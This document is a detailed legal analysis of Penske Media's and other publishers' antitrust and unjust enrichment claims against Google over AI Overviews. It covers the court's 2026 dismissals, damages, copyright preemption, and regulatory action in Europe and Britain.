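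The March 2026 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sets out the publishers' allegations. They said Google supplied 95% of news publishers' search traffic, and Emmerich's figures for the next two search engines, DuckDuckGo and Brave, were both below 0.2%. They also said Helena World Chronicle had posted body-camera footage it obtained through a public records request, but Google directed people who found the video in search to a YouTube channel that had copied it.

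The publishers accused Google of protecting its search monopoly through a "monopoly broth" of misconduct that included contracts with browser and phone makers, purchases of other companies, the use of news without payment, and the destruction of evidence. They also claimed that Google had monopolized online news or tried to, had tied search traffic to news content, and had illegally acquired Android, YouTube and the AI company DeepMind. Finally, they alleged that Google's 2016 search agreement with Apple was a deal between potential competitors to keep Apple from building a search engine.

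Mehta dismissed all five counts. He accepted that Google might have stifled competition in the search market, but held that the publishers lacked standing to sue over it. Their lost profits, higher costs and missing licence fees had harmed them as news publishers, in a different market. The publishers had argued that with more search engines to choose from, they could have bargained for better terms. Mehta took this as confirmation that they were suppliers to a market where competition had weakened, like a farmer who supplied restaurants that had closed.

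The Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now* described how a small publisher named Bagley was coping after the ruling. He ran three papers with two part-time employees and some freelance reporters, while also working as a community college's athletic director and teaching history. Under Mehta's reasoning, Google could seriously damage a business like that without giving its owner a claim about the search market.

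He also rejected the idea that the publishers were buying traffic from Google. He wrote that they could not both sell articles for traffic and buy that traffic, because the traffic would then be both the product and the payment. This is unconvincing, since each side of a barter both buys and sells, as when someone swaps eggs for flour.

Mehta's other, better reason was that the publishers had alleged no facts showing that Google had agreed to trade anything. He wrote that Google generally crawls the web without paying, and that news sites voluntarily make their pages available "in the hope" that people will visit.

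Mehta assumed, without deciding, that online news was a real market, but he found no plausible allegation that Google had monopoly power in it. The publishers had estimated Google's share at 66% by counting every visit over a year, whatever its purpose, to 215 supposed news sites, including Reddit, Facebook and TikTok. Google's sites and YouTube received more than 767 billion of those visits.

This method counted a person watching an old music video on YouTube as a visitor to Google's news business. It also appeared to leave out people who read the New York Times or CNN in an app. Mehta called the publishers' inference "utterly fanciful". He added that a large share does not prove monopoly power if new competitors can easily enter the market, and the publishers had admitted that starting an online news site was relatively easy.

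He rejected the tying claim too, treating AI Overviews as part of search. The challenge to the acquisitions failed for lack of standing and market power, and because it came too late. Google had bought Android in 2005, YouTube in 2006 and DeepMind in 2014, and a plaintiff normally has four years to seek damages.

The publishers said that the time limit for suing had restarted because Google had since put these businesses to new uses, such as producing AI summaries of news on Android phones. Mehta answered that new features did not amount to a new use, because otherwise a company that kept improving a business it had bought could be sued over the purchase indefinitely. The publishers also accused Google of concealing its conduct, but they had not described any act of deception or explained how they had tried to uncover the facts.

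Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers’ ‘Monopoly Broth’ Antitrust Claims* (2026) reported that the publishers lacked standing and that their claims were too late, but the time limit applied only to the claims about acquisitions. This mattered to Penske because it was suing over AI products that Google had introduced recently.

### What the March ruling meant for Penske

The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026) called the decision a setback for Penske but not a "death knell". Penske had avoided several of the newspapers' problems, since it was not challenging old acquisitions or relying on the 66% figure. It also described more clearly a market in which Google obtained content from publishers, and alleged that Google had underpaid it there. This partly answered Mehta's view that publishers suffered their losses outside the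 market where competition was impaired.

But Mehta had rejected an argument very similar to Penske's. Penske, too, had said that in a competitive market it could turn to other search engines if Google's terms were bad. It had also argued that *West Penn Allegheny v. UPMC* (2010), an appeals court decision about a hospital group, did not apply because it concerned unrelated markets. In March, Mehta read that decision more broadly, to mean that a supplier does not suffer an antitrust injury when competition weakens in the market it sells into.

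Penske claimed to be both a supplier to Google and a buyer from it, and both claims also required a trade between them. Mehta concluded in September that Penske had only an expectation, and he had already remarked in March that publishers opened their sites "in the hope" of visits. If there was no trade, Google had not bought Penske's articles at too low a price, and Penske had not bought traffic.

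A footnote in the March opinion also weakened the theory about rivals' costs. Mehta noted that the newspapers had not alleged any effect on Google's competitors, and wrote that Bing and DuckDuckGo could acquire news for search and AI as Google did. Penske had alleged such an effect and could cite the licensing deals, but it now had to convince a judge who had already described the same material as available to everyone.

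### Was Google an online publisher?

Penske's leveraging and attempted monopolization claims depended on a second market, online publishing, which it defined as "news articles, periodicals, reports, and other types of information" available on websites and apps in the United States. It excluded print because online publishers need different skills, such as building websites and helping pages rank well in search. As evidence that others recognized this market, Penske cited university courses in digital media and the "Digital Newspapers & Magazines" category used by the data company Statista.

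Google said the definition was too broad, and its final phrase, "other types of information", does seem to cover almost anything, including a recipe blog, a hospital's advice page and Wikipedia. Statista's category was also much narrower than Penske's.

Economists usually define a market by asking what customers would switch to. Someone who can't get Variety's analysis of the film industry is unlikely to settle for advice on infant formula from SheKnows, though Penske publishes both. Penske answered that courts can group different products together when this reflects how an industry works, and that no market has exact boundaries. This was a reasonable reply at an early stage of the case, especially since many of these sites compete for the same advertising. But defining the market more broadly also made it harder for Penske to show that Google could dominate it.

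Penske argued that Google became a publisher when it acted as "an answer engine", displaying text for people to read on the results page instead of sending them elsewhere. Google had not hired writers and editors, but a company can publish other people's work, as newspapers do when they license articles from Reuters or the Associated Press. Google itself began licensing content from Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, in 2007, after settling the agency's lawsuit over the use of its material on Google News.

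Penske also had useful evidence from the industry. In its 2024 annual report to investors, the New York Times listed search engines and generative AI products among its competitors for readers and advertising. AI Overviews plausibly compete with articles for people's attention, particularly when someone wants a quick answer. But Penske had to show more than competition for its claims to succeed.

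### How close to a monopoly?

Penske's leveraging claim relied on *Virgin Atlantic v. British Airways* (2001), in which an appeals court listed three elements: having monopoly power in one market, using that power to gain a competitive advantage in a second, and causing injury as a result. The court also required a threat of the high prices or reduced quality that usually go with a large market share. Under the three elements alone, Google could be liable without coming close to a monopoly in publishing.

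Google argued that the Supreme Court had ruled out leveraging as a separate claim. Penske called this argument unsupported and cited courts that still recognized the claim. Google had the stronger position. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a company acting alone violates section 2 only if it monopolizes a market or dangerously threatens to do so. The Court applied this requirement to leveraging in a footnote in *Trinko*. Penske's leveraging claim therefore probably added little to its claim of attempted monopolization.

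Penske urged Mehta to allow the leveraging claim because he had already found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly. Google had cited no case that rejected such a claim in those circumstances. But the earlier finding concerned Google's power in search, and Penske still had to show what Google was likely to achieve in publishing.

Attempted monopolization requires anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize, and a "dangerous probability" of success. In the decisions Penske cited, courts set no fixed minimum market share. They considered the company's share along with the strength of its competitors, the barriers facing new ones and the direction of the industry. In his *Fotobom* decision, Mehta let a claim about Google's Android keyboard app proceed because the facts plausibly suggested a share above 50%, though he called it a "close call".

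Penske asserted that Google's share of online publishing was "significant" but gave no figure. It relied on two statistics: more than 80% of searches that show an AI Overview end without a click, and nearly 90% of the queries that trigger one are informational. Both describe Google searches, so neither measures Google's share of online publishing.

The figures also leave out everyone who reaches a publisher without using Google, as about half of Penske's visitors did. Penske did not estimate Google's share, while the newspapers in the *Helena* case had offered a bad estimate.

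Penske instead asked Mehta to consider the industry's future. It predicted that publishers would lose readers to Google, cut staff and produce less original work, and that some would close. Google suggested that fewer clicks affected only the supply of search traffic. Penske's answer was convincing, because publishers use income from those visits to pay for their articles.

Publishers could decline without Google gaining a publishing monopoly. AI Overviews rely on other people's articles, so each publisher that closed would leave Google with less to summarize. Google would also need some protection against new publishers before it could safely offer readers a worse product. Penske argued that new sites would struggle to attract readers who stayed on Google's results page, and that competitors might need costly AI systems of their own. Finding readers is a real problem, but the need for AI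 systems is less obvious, since Penske's many competitors could publish articles without them.

Penske also cited *United States v. Microsoft* for the principle that barriers to entry need not exist yet if a company would probably create them after dominating the market. The decision was a doubtful precedent for Penske because the appeals court rejected the claim that Microsoft had attempted to monopolize browsers. The court found that the government had neither properly defined a browser market nor shown that barriers to entry protected it.

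Penske's evidence of intent was limited too. It cited the internal document describing a "forced choice", Google's wish to avoid drawing attention to its decision not to offer an opt-out, and a Google scientist's acknowledgement that direct answers reduce traffic to websites. These suggest that Google knew its plans could hurt publishers and went ahead anyway. But Google could have done so to keep up with ChatGPT, without wanting to monopolize publishing. Penske said in its complaint that Google had accelerated its AI work in response to OpenAI.

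Mehta dismissed all these claims with the rest of the case in September 2026. Press reports focused on the missing agreement and his view that AI Overviews are part of search, and gave little indication of how he dealt with standing, monopoly maintenance or online publishing. He may have repeated his reasoning from March. He could also have dismissed the claims together without measuring Google's share of any market, because Penske relied on much the same conduct for all of them. If Google's use of publishers' articles was not anticompetitive, it could not support a claim of monopoly maintenance, leveraging or attempted monopolization.

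## The unjust enrichment claim and the remedies Penske sought

The five antitrust counts in Penske's original complaint relied on different legal theories but asked for much the same things. The sixth count, unjust enrichment, came from state law and did not require Penske to show any harm to competition. Penske set out what it wanted from all six at the end of the complaint, in a short passage that lawyers call the prayer for relief. Penske Media asked for:

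- "compensatory damages, restitution, disgorgement" and any other remedy the law allowed
- a permanent court order against "the unlawful and unfair conduct" described in the complaint
- its costs, expenses and lawyers' fees
- anything else the court considered just

Penske also demanded a jury trial. It did not name a sum, though the introduction referred to "millions of dollars of harm". The prayer for relief asked only for a permanent order, which a court grants at the end of a case, so Google could have kept using Penske's articles through years of litigation.

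The group of companies asking for this money seems to have shrunk. Penske's lawyers filed the complaint for the parent company and 14 subsidiaries, but they signed the February 2026 brief for the parent and only nine of them. The brief omitted the publishers of Artforum, ARTnews, Sourcing Journal, Sportico and Vibe.

### Triple damages

Damages compensate a plaintiff for what it lost. If a private company proves that an antitrust violation injured its business, the Clayton Act triples its damages and makes the defendant pay its reasonable legal fees. The tripling is automatic, so it made little difference that Penske mentioned it in each antitrust count but left it out of the prayer for relief, the complaint's list of requested remedies. Congress wanted to make expensive antitrust cases worth bringing and to deter companies that might otherwise expect to get away with a violation.

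If a jury found that Google's antitrust violation had cost Penske a hypothetical $10 million, the judge would triple that amount, and Google would owe $30 million plus Penske's legal fees. If Penske won $10 million for unjust enrichment alone, it would receive only that amount.

Penske claimed two kinds of loss in every antitrust count. One was the licence fees Google would have paid in a competitive market to republish Penske's articles, train models on them and ground AI answers in them. The other was the advertising, affiliate and subscription revenue Penske would have earned from readers who no longer visited its sites.

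To calculate the fees, an economist would have to estimate what Google would have offered to pay if Penske could refuse without losing its place in search. To calculate the loss from reduced traffic, the economist would estimate how many visits Penske lost and multiply that number by what it earns from a typical visit, adjusting for readers who were likely to buy something or subscribe.

Penske could not simply add lost licensing income to lost advertising income. If it had sold Google the right to use its articles in AI Overviews, it would have received a fee, but many readers would still have stopped at the AI answer. Refusing might have kept more readers, but Penske would then have received no fee. The complaint's introduction described the two kinds of income as alternatives, but the individual counts claimed both without explaining how they fit together.

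Suppose the invented $10 million consisted of $6 million in licence fees and $4 million in revenue from lost visits. If Penske would have agreed to license its articles, its loss is the $6 million, which triples to $18 million. If it would have refused, its loss is the $4 million, which triples to $12 million. An award of $30 million would pay Penske both for selling its articles and for keeping them. Penske could have claimed part of both amounts if, for example, it would have sold the training rights and refused everything else.

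The lost-visits figure also depends on what Google would have done if it had obeyed the law, because a court measures damages against that scenario. If Google had paid willing publishers for their articles, AI Overviews would still have appeared above Penske's links and answered many of the same questions. In that case, Agarwal and Sen's finding that Overviews cut clicks by about 38% would overstate Penske's loss from reciprocal dealing, even if it described Penske's sites exactly.

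The tying claim would have supported a larger award for lost visits. A court would compare Penske's visits with those it would have received if people could search without AI Overviews. Penske could still claim only for lost visits from readers who would have turned Overviews off.

### The price of an article

Penske pointed to other companies' licensing deals to show that Google would have paid something. The only price it gave in the complaint's passages on licensing and unjust enrichment was the estimate of "tens of millions" of dollars for OpenAI's deal with Axel Springer. It also mentioned OpenAI's agreement with the Associated Press but gave no price. The revenue share Perplexity had offered publishers had no fixed value, because it depended on how often Perplexity cited them and how much Perplexity earned.

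Penske acknowledged in its complaint that reporters had called this market "opaque" because the companies rarely disclose their terms. It cited an estimate that the market for AI content could be worth close to $30 billion a year by 2034. That forecast suggests buyers expect to spend heavily, but it doesn't show what a publisher of entertainment news could have charged Google in 2025.

Penske also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said after the New York Times sued OpenAI that the company wanted to pay the newspaper "a lot of money" to display its content. The quote is useful evidence that displaying articles has a price, but much weaker evidence that training on them does, because according to the headline of the CNBC article Penske cited, ChatGPT didn't need the newspaper's data.

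Two court decisions had mentioned a market for training material. In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* (2025), a judge wrote that within five years, licensing books for AI training might be as normal as licensing them for films. Penske also quoted a reference to "an emerging market" for such licences in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). But that reference came in a ruling that training on copyrighted books was lawful, and a company that can lawfully train on a text without permission has much less reason to pay for it.

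The licensing deals are imperfect guides to price for a similar reason. Some AI companies may have paid partly to avoid being sued, which would push prices above the value of the articles. But Penske argued that Google's free use gave other companies less reason to pay, which would push prices down. An expert witness would have had to allow for both effects, and for the difference between a large general news publisher and a company that mostly covers entertainment and fashion.

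More licensing deals followed. In its February 2026 brief, Penske Media wrote that the licensing market was still maturing and that Microsoft had introduced ways for publishers to earn money from AI uses of their work. It offered to add such evidence if the judge let it amend its complaint again.

By autumn 2026 Google was paying some publishers too. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Verge, described a pilot in which Google pays about 100 publishers for contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. Abu-Fadel reported that Google pays when a publisher's content contributes significantly to some of its AI answers.

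Mehta did not rely on the pilot in his ruling, but it would have helped Penske at a trial. It suggests that Google sees some separate value in using articles for AI answers and has a way to estimate how much a publisher contributed. It would not have settled the price, because Google was still choosing whom to pay and could use most other sites' pages for free.

### An order to change Google's conduct

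Damages would have compensated Penske for past harm, while an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, would have governed Google's conduct from then on. Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires, so a court could not have simply ordered Google to stop the conduct alleged in the 97-page complaint. Penske did not draft an injunction, so the two companies would have had to argue over the wording later.

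An order addressing Penske's main complaint would have made Google let publishers allow their articles to be listed in search without also allowing other uses. Penske could then have withheld its articles from those other uses until Google offered a licence fee, though the order would not have set one. Penske would have had more bargaining power over exclusive material, such as Rolling Stone's interviews with Ozzy Osbourne, than over facts that Google could get from dozens of other sites.

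But by Penske's own reasoning, separate permissions would not have been enough, because publishers that opted out would lose prominence to those that did not. A remedy for that would have had to cover how Google arranges its results, and perhaps whether it could offer AI Mode without ordinary links. Judges are wary of supervising a product that closely, and Mehta had already refused the more modest opt-out that the government requested in 2025.

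The opt-out that Google introduced in 2026 had also reduced what an injunction could add. An injunction could still have covered featured snippets and training, and it would have been harder for Google to reverse. Google can change a setting it offers American publishers voluntarily, but it could be held in contempt of court for disobeying an injunction.

### Paying back what Google gained

The unjust enrichment claim was about what Google gained. A plaintiff normally recovers what it lost, but courts sometimes make a defendant hand over its gain instead. Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's racehorse without asking, wins a £5,000 prize and returns the horse unharmed. The neighbour has lost very little, but a court could still make the man pay a fair hire fee, say £200, or hand over the prize.

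In its complaint, Penske said Google should pay "a fair price" for using Penske's content to train and ground AI models, give up the profits it had earned from doing so, or both. Lawyers call the surrender of profits disgorgement, and often use restitution as the broader term for returning a benefit.

As part of its evidence that Google had benefited, Penske Media cited increases in the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The price rose about 4.6% the day after Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023, 8.6% in the two days after Google presented an AI-powered search engine that May, and 5% after Google announced Gemini. Penske acknowledged that the price had "briefly dipped" in between because Bard gave inaccurate information in a promotional video. Reuters, which Penske cited for this, reported in its headline that Alphabet's shares had dived.

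These share price movements are poor evidence of what Google owed Penske. A higher share price directly enriches shareholders rather than Google. It also reflects what investors expect from Google's engineers, computers and customers, as well as its training data. The figures don't separate Penske's contribution from that of millions of other websites.

Google's sales were more relevant. It charged for Gemini subscriptions, sold advertising around its AI search features, and charged business customers to ground a model's answers in Google Search through its Vertex AI service. Google told investors in April 2025 that it was making money from AI Overviews at the same rate as from traditional search results.

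Penske treated that last statement as proof of enrichment, but it also complicates the claim. If a search with an AI Overview earns Google the same as a search without one, Google gains extra revenue only if people search more often or if AI answers stop them from leaving for a competitor. The second effect could be very valuable to Google, but its value would be hard to measure and even harder to divide among the publishers whose articles Google used.

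The complaint also measured Google's enrichment by the cost of producing the articles. Penske said it spent tens of millions of dollars a year on the employees and contributors who made its content, and that Google had avoided costs "ranging into the hundreds of millions of dollars". That figure greatly overstates Google's saving. A cinema that shows a film without permission avoids the rental fee, not the cost of making the film. Penske also kept its articles and continued to earn money from them.

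### Was the enrichment unjust?

久遠 reported that the claim was under the law of California, where both companies have their headquarters. Penske Media said in its brief, quoting the appeals court decision *ESG Capital Partners v. Stratos* (2016), that a plaintiff must show that the defendant "received and unjustly retained a benefit at the plaintiff's expense". Penske said Google had received valuable articles and kept the resulting income and rise in share price. The expense to Penske was lost traffic and a drop in the value of its content to other buyers.

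Google objected that California law did not support a separate claim for unjust enrichment. California courts have long disagreed over whether it is a separate claim or only a reason for awarding restitution when another claim succeeds. Penske said that the cases Google cited were out of date. It cited *Bruton v. Gerber* (2017), in which a federal appeals court let such a claim proceed, and a 2025 trial court decision that did the same. *Bruton* is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but it supported Penske's description of the recent trend.

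Penske also had a fallback claim in quasi-contract, which Google accepted was part of California law. In quasi-contract, a court makes the defendant pay as if it had promised to, because keeping the benefit for free would be unfair. For example, a doctor who treats an unconscious patient can recover a reasonable fee even though the patient agreed to nothing. The claim suited Penske's situation unusually well because quasi-contract exists for cases where the parties made no agreement. Mehta rejected the section 1 claim because he saw no agreement between Google and publishers.

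For its other objection, Google relied on *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a judge dismissed an unjust enrichment claim over AI training because the plaintiffs had not alleged that OpenAI gained its benefit through "fraud, mistake, coercion, or request". Penske answered that it had alleged coercion in detail.

That is a real difference from *Tremblay*, and the "forced choice" document gave Penske some evidence for it. But the argument made Penske's state-law claim depend on much the same facts as its antitrust claims. If antitrust law allows a monopolist to set these terms, a judge may hesitate to call the resulting benefit unjust. Penske could reply that conduct can be unfair without harming competition, but it mostly attributed the unfairness to Google's monopoly.

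### The copyright claim Penske did not bring

None of Penske's counts alleged copyright infringement. CJR (2025), the website of the Columbia Journalism Review, described the antitrust approach as a new strategy after two defeats for authors in June 2025. A federal judge ruled in Anthropic's favour, and a week later another threw out a lawsuit against Meta by authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Some legal experts told CJR that Penske's approach might succeed where the earlier cases failed.

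Copyright still mattered to the unjust enrichment claim because the federal Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Without this rule, each state could create its own version of copyright, and companies could owe money under state law for uses that federal law permits.

Penske Media tried to avoid this problem in advance. It wrote that models do not memorize many of the works they train on, and that AI Overviews are often not "substantially similar" to the articles behind them. It argued that these uses were therefore "distinct acts of exploitation" outside the Copyright Act, and it sought payment for them.

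The argument has two weaknesses. First, preemption can apply even where a copyright claim would fail, because Congress may have meant to leave the use unrestricted. Second, Penske itself said Google trained the model by first "storing encoded copies" of the works in computer memory, then repeatedly passing those copies through the model with some words hidden and adjusting it to guess those words better. Making copies is the main thing copyright regulates, whether or not the finished model can reproduce them.

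Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that, three months after Penske sued, Judge Sidney Stein in New York held that the Copyright Act preempted an unjust enrichment claim by Ziff Davis, a digital publisher that had accused OpenAI of training models on its works. The decision did not bind Mehta. Penske could also distinguish it by pointing to coercion, since a state-law claim can survive preemption if it requires proof of something that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement.

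In its February 2026 brief, Penske did not mention preemption when answering Google's objections to the unjust enrichment claim. Google may not have raised it at that stage. It would have had good reason to do so later, because preemption could have ended the claim before the court examined coercion or profits.

### Why the claim could return in a state court

Mehta never decided whether Google had been unjustly enriched. 久遠 reported that after the antitrust claims failed, the state-law claims ended without the court considering them. Federal courts may hear a state-law claim that arises from the same facts as a federal one, but when the federal claims fail early, judges usually leave the state-law claims to state courts.

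Penske would probably have to pursue the claim alone in state court. Federal courts can hear state-law disputes between citizens of different states, but Penske Media and Alphabet are both Delaware corporations headquartered in California. The unjust enrichment claim could return to federal court if an appeals court revived one of the antitrust claims.

A judge who declines to hear a state-law claim does not decide its merits, so the plaintiff can normally file it again. Federal law also pauses the state's deadline for suing while the claim is in federal court and for at least 30 days after its dismissal. The pause does not restore time that had already run out, so complaints about early training, which began well before AI Overviews launched in May 2024, could be too late.

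In a state court, Penske would no longer need to define a market or show that AI Overviews were a separate product from search. But it could no longer win triple damages or an antitrust order changing how Google treats publishers. Google could argue that Mehta's finding about the missing agreement still bound Penske, although quasi-contract requires no agreement. Google could also argue that copyright law preempts the claim, and Penske would then have to explain why a claim about the use of its articles was not a copyright claim.

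## The dismissal and what followed

Judge Mehta decided Penske's and Chegg's cases together on 30 September 2026 in a 41-page opinion, according to The A.V. Club's *Judge tosses out antitrust lawsuits against Google*. He granted Google's motions to dismiss both amended complaints, rejecting every federal claim. He found no agreement to trade articles for traffic and no separate product for Google to tie to search. 久遠 reported that he rejected the attempted monopolization claim because the plaintiffs had defined the market too vaguely.

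In a passage quoted by The A.V. Club, Mehta wrote only that the companies had not pleaded enough facts to establish "the particular antitrust violations they alleged". Bryant made the ruling sound broader, writing that Mehta had said antitrust laws don't apply to AI Overviews of news stories. At a hearing in August, Mehta had said that product improvements weren't "fully immune" from antitrust scrutiny, as May (2026) reported in *Google's AI search built on 'backs of publishers,' US judge says*. A publisher could still challenge AI Overviews under the Sherman Act with a better legal theory.

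### Chegg's suit

Chegg, an American company that sells students subscriptions to step-by-step solutions to questions from their courses, sued Google in the same court on 24 February 2025, more than six months before Penske did. It argued that Google was using its material to produce AI answers that made a visit to its site unnecessary.

On the day Chegg sued, its chief executive, Nathan Schultz, told investors that visits by non-subscribers were 49% lower in January 2025 than a year earlier. The decline in the second quarter of 2024 had been only 8%. Schultz blamed AI Overviews and said the company was considering a sale. These figures are more informative than anything Penske disclosed, because they are dated and show the decline getting steeper as Google expanded the feature.

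They still don't isolate the cause. In May 2023, a year before Google launched AI Overviews, Chegg warned investors that ChatGPT was slowing its customer growth, and its shares lost nearly half their value in a day.

Chegg's business has continued to shrink. According to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026), its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $46.5 million, 40% less than a year earlier. Revenue from its academic services halved, to $30 million. Chegg attributed the fall to lower site traffic and fewer subscribers. It also cited added pressure from students' use of free and paid AI services, which a win against Google would not have reversed.

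Chegg and Penske made much the same legal case. Both objected that Google used their content without paying for it or offering a meaningful opt-out (Slashdot, *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search*, 2026). Penske also accused Google of tying AI Overviews to search, a difference Singh identified in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (2026).

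Chegg and Penske differed more in their businesses than in their claims. An AI Overview can contain the whole solution to a physics problem, but someone who wants to read a long Rolling Stone interview still has to open the article, so Chegg could argue more convincingly that AI answers replaced its product. Penske, however, had more material that Google would struggle to find elsewhere. Neither advantage mattered much after Mehta decided that publishers and Google had no agreement to trade.

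### Sympathy from the judge

After Mehta dismissed the newspapers' case in March 2026, Chegg and Penske asked for oral argument. They said their claims and briefing differed from the newspapers' "in outcome-determinative ways", according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026). MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument* reported that Mehta denied the motion as "unnecessary", but he still held a hearing on 25 August.

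May reported the judge as saying that Google had been "vacuuming" up publishers' content to improve its AI search results in a way that "seems really unfair", but he ruled for Google five weeks later.

The judge wrote that he was not "unsympathetic to the situation publishers now find themselves in", but that the issue was for Congress or regulators to consider. By Abu-Fadel's account, he reasoned that antitrust law cannot substitute for lawmakers' power to address the economic harm innovation may cause. She also pointed out that he did not say Congress should act.

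The judge's sympathy is consistent with his ruling, because the test in American antitrust law is whether conduct harms competition, and conduct can be unfair without doing so. His deference to Congress is most persuasive on payment, because a court deciding what Google owes for each use of an article would have to set prices for an enormous number of websites and revise them whenever Google changed its product.

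It is less persuasive about choice. Penske also wanted to stay in search without supplying AI answers, and antitrust courts sometimes order a company to stop attaching conditions to what it sells. Penske could add that Congress wrote the Sherman Act in general terms so that judges could apply it to practices nobody had thought of in 1890. But Mehta could not order even a modest remedy without first finding a violation.

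### A final order that allowed another suit

Mehta dismissed the cases without prejudice, which means that the companies may bring the same claims again. His order was still final and appealable because the court had finished with these particular cases.

The federal appeals court in Washington explained the distinction in *Ciralsky v. CIA* (2004). If a judge dismisses only the complaint, the case normally stays open for the plaintiff to file a corrected version, so there is no final decision to appeal. Dismissing the whole action ends the case, and the plaintiff can appeal even if it could also file a new lawsuit.

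Google had asked for a dismissal with prejudice, which would have barred the companies from suing again over the same claims. Mehta closed the cases but left the companies free to sue again.

Penske and Chegg had 30 days from the judgment to file a notice of appeal. The appeals court would then have considered the legal questions afresh, still assuming that the alleged facts were true. If they had won, the case would have gone back to Mehta so that both sides could start gathering evidence, but they would not have received any money at that stage.

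They could also have asked Mehta, within 28 days, to reopen the judgment and accept an improved complaint. Judges seldom agree to this unless they have made a clear error or the plaintiff has found new evidence. Such a motion pauses the deadline for an appeal.

A new lawsuit is the slowest route, but Penske would have the most time to file it. Under the four-year limit on antitrust damages, claims about the American launch of AI Overviews would not begin to expire until May 2028. But the court's rules treat a refiled suit between the same parties as related to the old one, so it would normally go back to Mehta. Penske would need a theory that did not depend on a trade, or new facts about its dealings with Google rather than more detail about lost traffic. One such fact would be a message in which Google promised publishers something in return for their articles.

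### No reported appeal

The deadline for an appeal fell at about the end of October. No news outlet appears to have reported an appeal, a revised complaint or a new suit by either company by early December 2026, but even the legal press can miss a notice of appeal, which can be a single page. A judge can extend the deadline only if the losing side asks within 30 days after it passes. That period had also ended by December, unless one of the companies had filed a motion that postponed the deadline.

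A separate appeal could still affect publishers. The Justice Department and Google have both appealed in the government's search case, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that they jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December. Penske had relied heavily on Mehta's finding in that case that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly. If the appeals court overturns that finding, the next publisher to sue will have to prove much more. If the court upholds it, publishers can keep using it to show Google's power over search, but it won't help them show that Google agreed to anything.

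### Reactions and a proposal for another case

Penske, Chegg and Google did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report relayed by Abu-Fadel. Some technology and entertainment outlets reacted strongly. In the headline *Judge gives Google legal permission to steal content for AI summaries* (2026), AppleInsider wrongly accused Mehta of approving theft. He had ruled on antitrust claims and had not considered whether Google infringed anyone's copyright.

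That question remains open for other publishers. Abu-Fadel noted that another federal appeals court had recently upheld Thomson Reuters's copyright victory over Ross Intelligence, which used material from the Westlaw legal research service to train a competing product. The case did not involve Google, but it shows that copying to build a rival AI product can be legally risky even where antitrust law provides no remedy.

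Singh responded more carefully in October, arguing that the court had rejected particular theories in all three publisher cases but had not settled whether Google's conduct was legal. She proposed a new claim based on Google's power as the dominant buyer of publishers' content.

In her account, Google acquires articles for two distinct purposes, to list them in search and to train and ground AI. A plaintiff could argue that Google ties the two acquisitions together. Suppose a valley's only fruit merchant will take an orchard's apples only if the orchard also gives it the pears. The orchard can object to that condition without showing that the merchant promised to sell any particular number of apples.

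This would avoid one of Mehta's main objections. Singh says he reasoned that Google promises publishers no particular amount of traffic, and that a publisher may get a lot, a little or none for many reasons. Her version doesn't need a promise about traffic, because the two things tied together are both things Google takes.

But a new case would still face some of the old problems. Penske had already described Google as a dominant buyer, and Mehta still did not consider it a purchase when a search engine crawls pages that publishers leave open. Courts also tolerate hard bargaining by buyers, which would count against the claim. And because of Google's 2026 opt-out, a new case would be stronger on Google's past conduct, and on training, than on its current treatment of publishers that could opt out.

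Singh thought the government should bring this case because the antitrust agencies are better equipped for a new kind of claim on such a large scale. The Justice Department can demand documents before it sues, whereas Penske had to describe an agreement before it could search Google's files for evidence of one. The government also does not have to show that it suffered an antitrust injury, the requirement that defeated much of the newspapers' case.

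A government lawsuit would have those advantages for publishers, but it would be slow, and the government would normally seek an order changing Google's behaviour rather than compensation for their losses. Its search case, filed in October 2020, was still on appeal six years later.

### Europe, Britain and Congress

The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation on 9 December 2025, three months after Penske sued. It said it would examine whether Google was using publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and whether publishers had to allow this use to keep their place in search. Penske had objected to almost exactly that condition. In April 2026 The Capitol Forum reported that European regulators were looking at opt-outs.

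European law may suit the complaint better than the Sherman Act. The EU's treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and it lists imposing unfair trading conditions as one such abuse. The Commission can pursue this abuse without proving that Google and publishers had an agreement. Mehta's remark that Google's conduct seemed unfair had no legal effect in the US case, but a similar judgement by the Commission could form part of a violation under EU law. Opening an investigation is not a finding against Google, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing one.

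In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a designation for companies with entrenched power in a digital market. This lets the authority set rules for Google's conduct without first proving a violation, and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover if it breaks them.

In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and requiring Google to credit them properly when it used their work. In June it imposed a requirement that prompted Google to introduce its opt-out. Like Mehta, who refused a similar measure in 2025, the authority needed evidence, but it did not have to tie its rule to a past offence as he did.

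A British rule probably changed Penske's options more than its own lawsuit did, because Google extended the opt-out worldwide. But the authority's powers cover only Google's services to British users, so it could not stop Google from withdrawing the setting in the United States. The opt-out also gave publishers no right to be paid.

The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, first introduced in Congress before AI Overviews existed, would have let news publishers negotiate jointly with the largest online platforms. A Senate committee approved versions in 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate did not vote on either.

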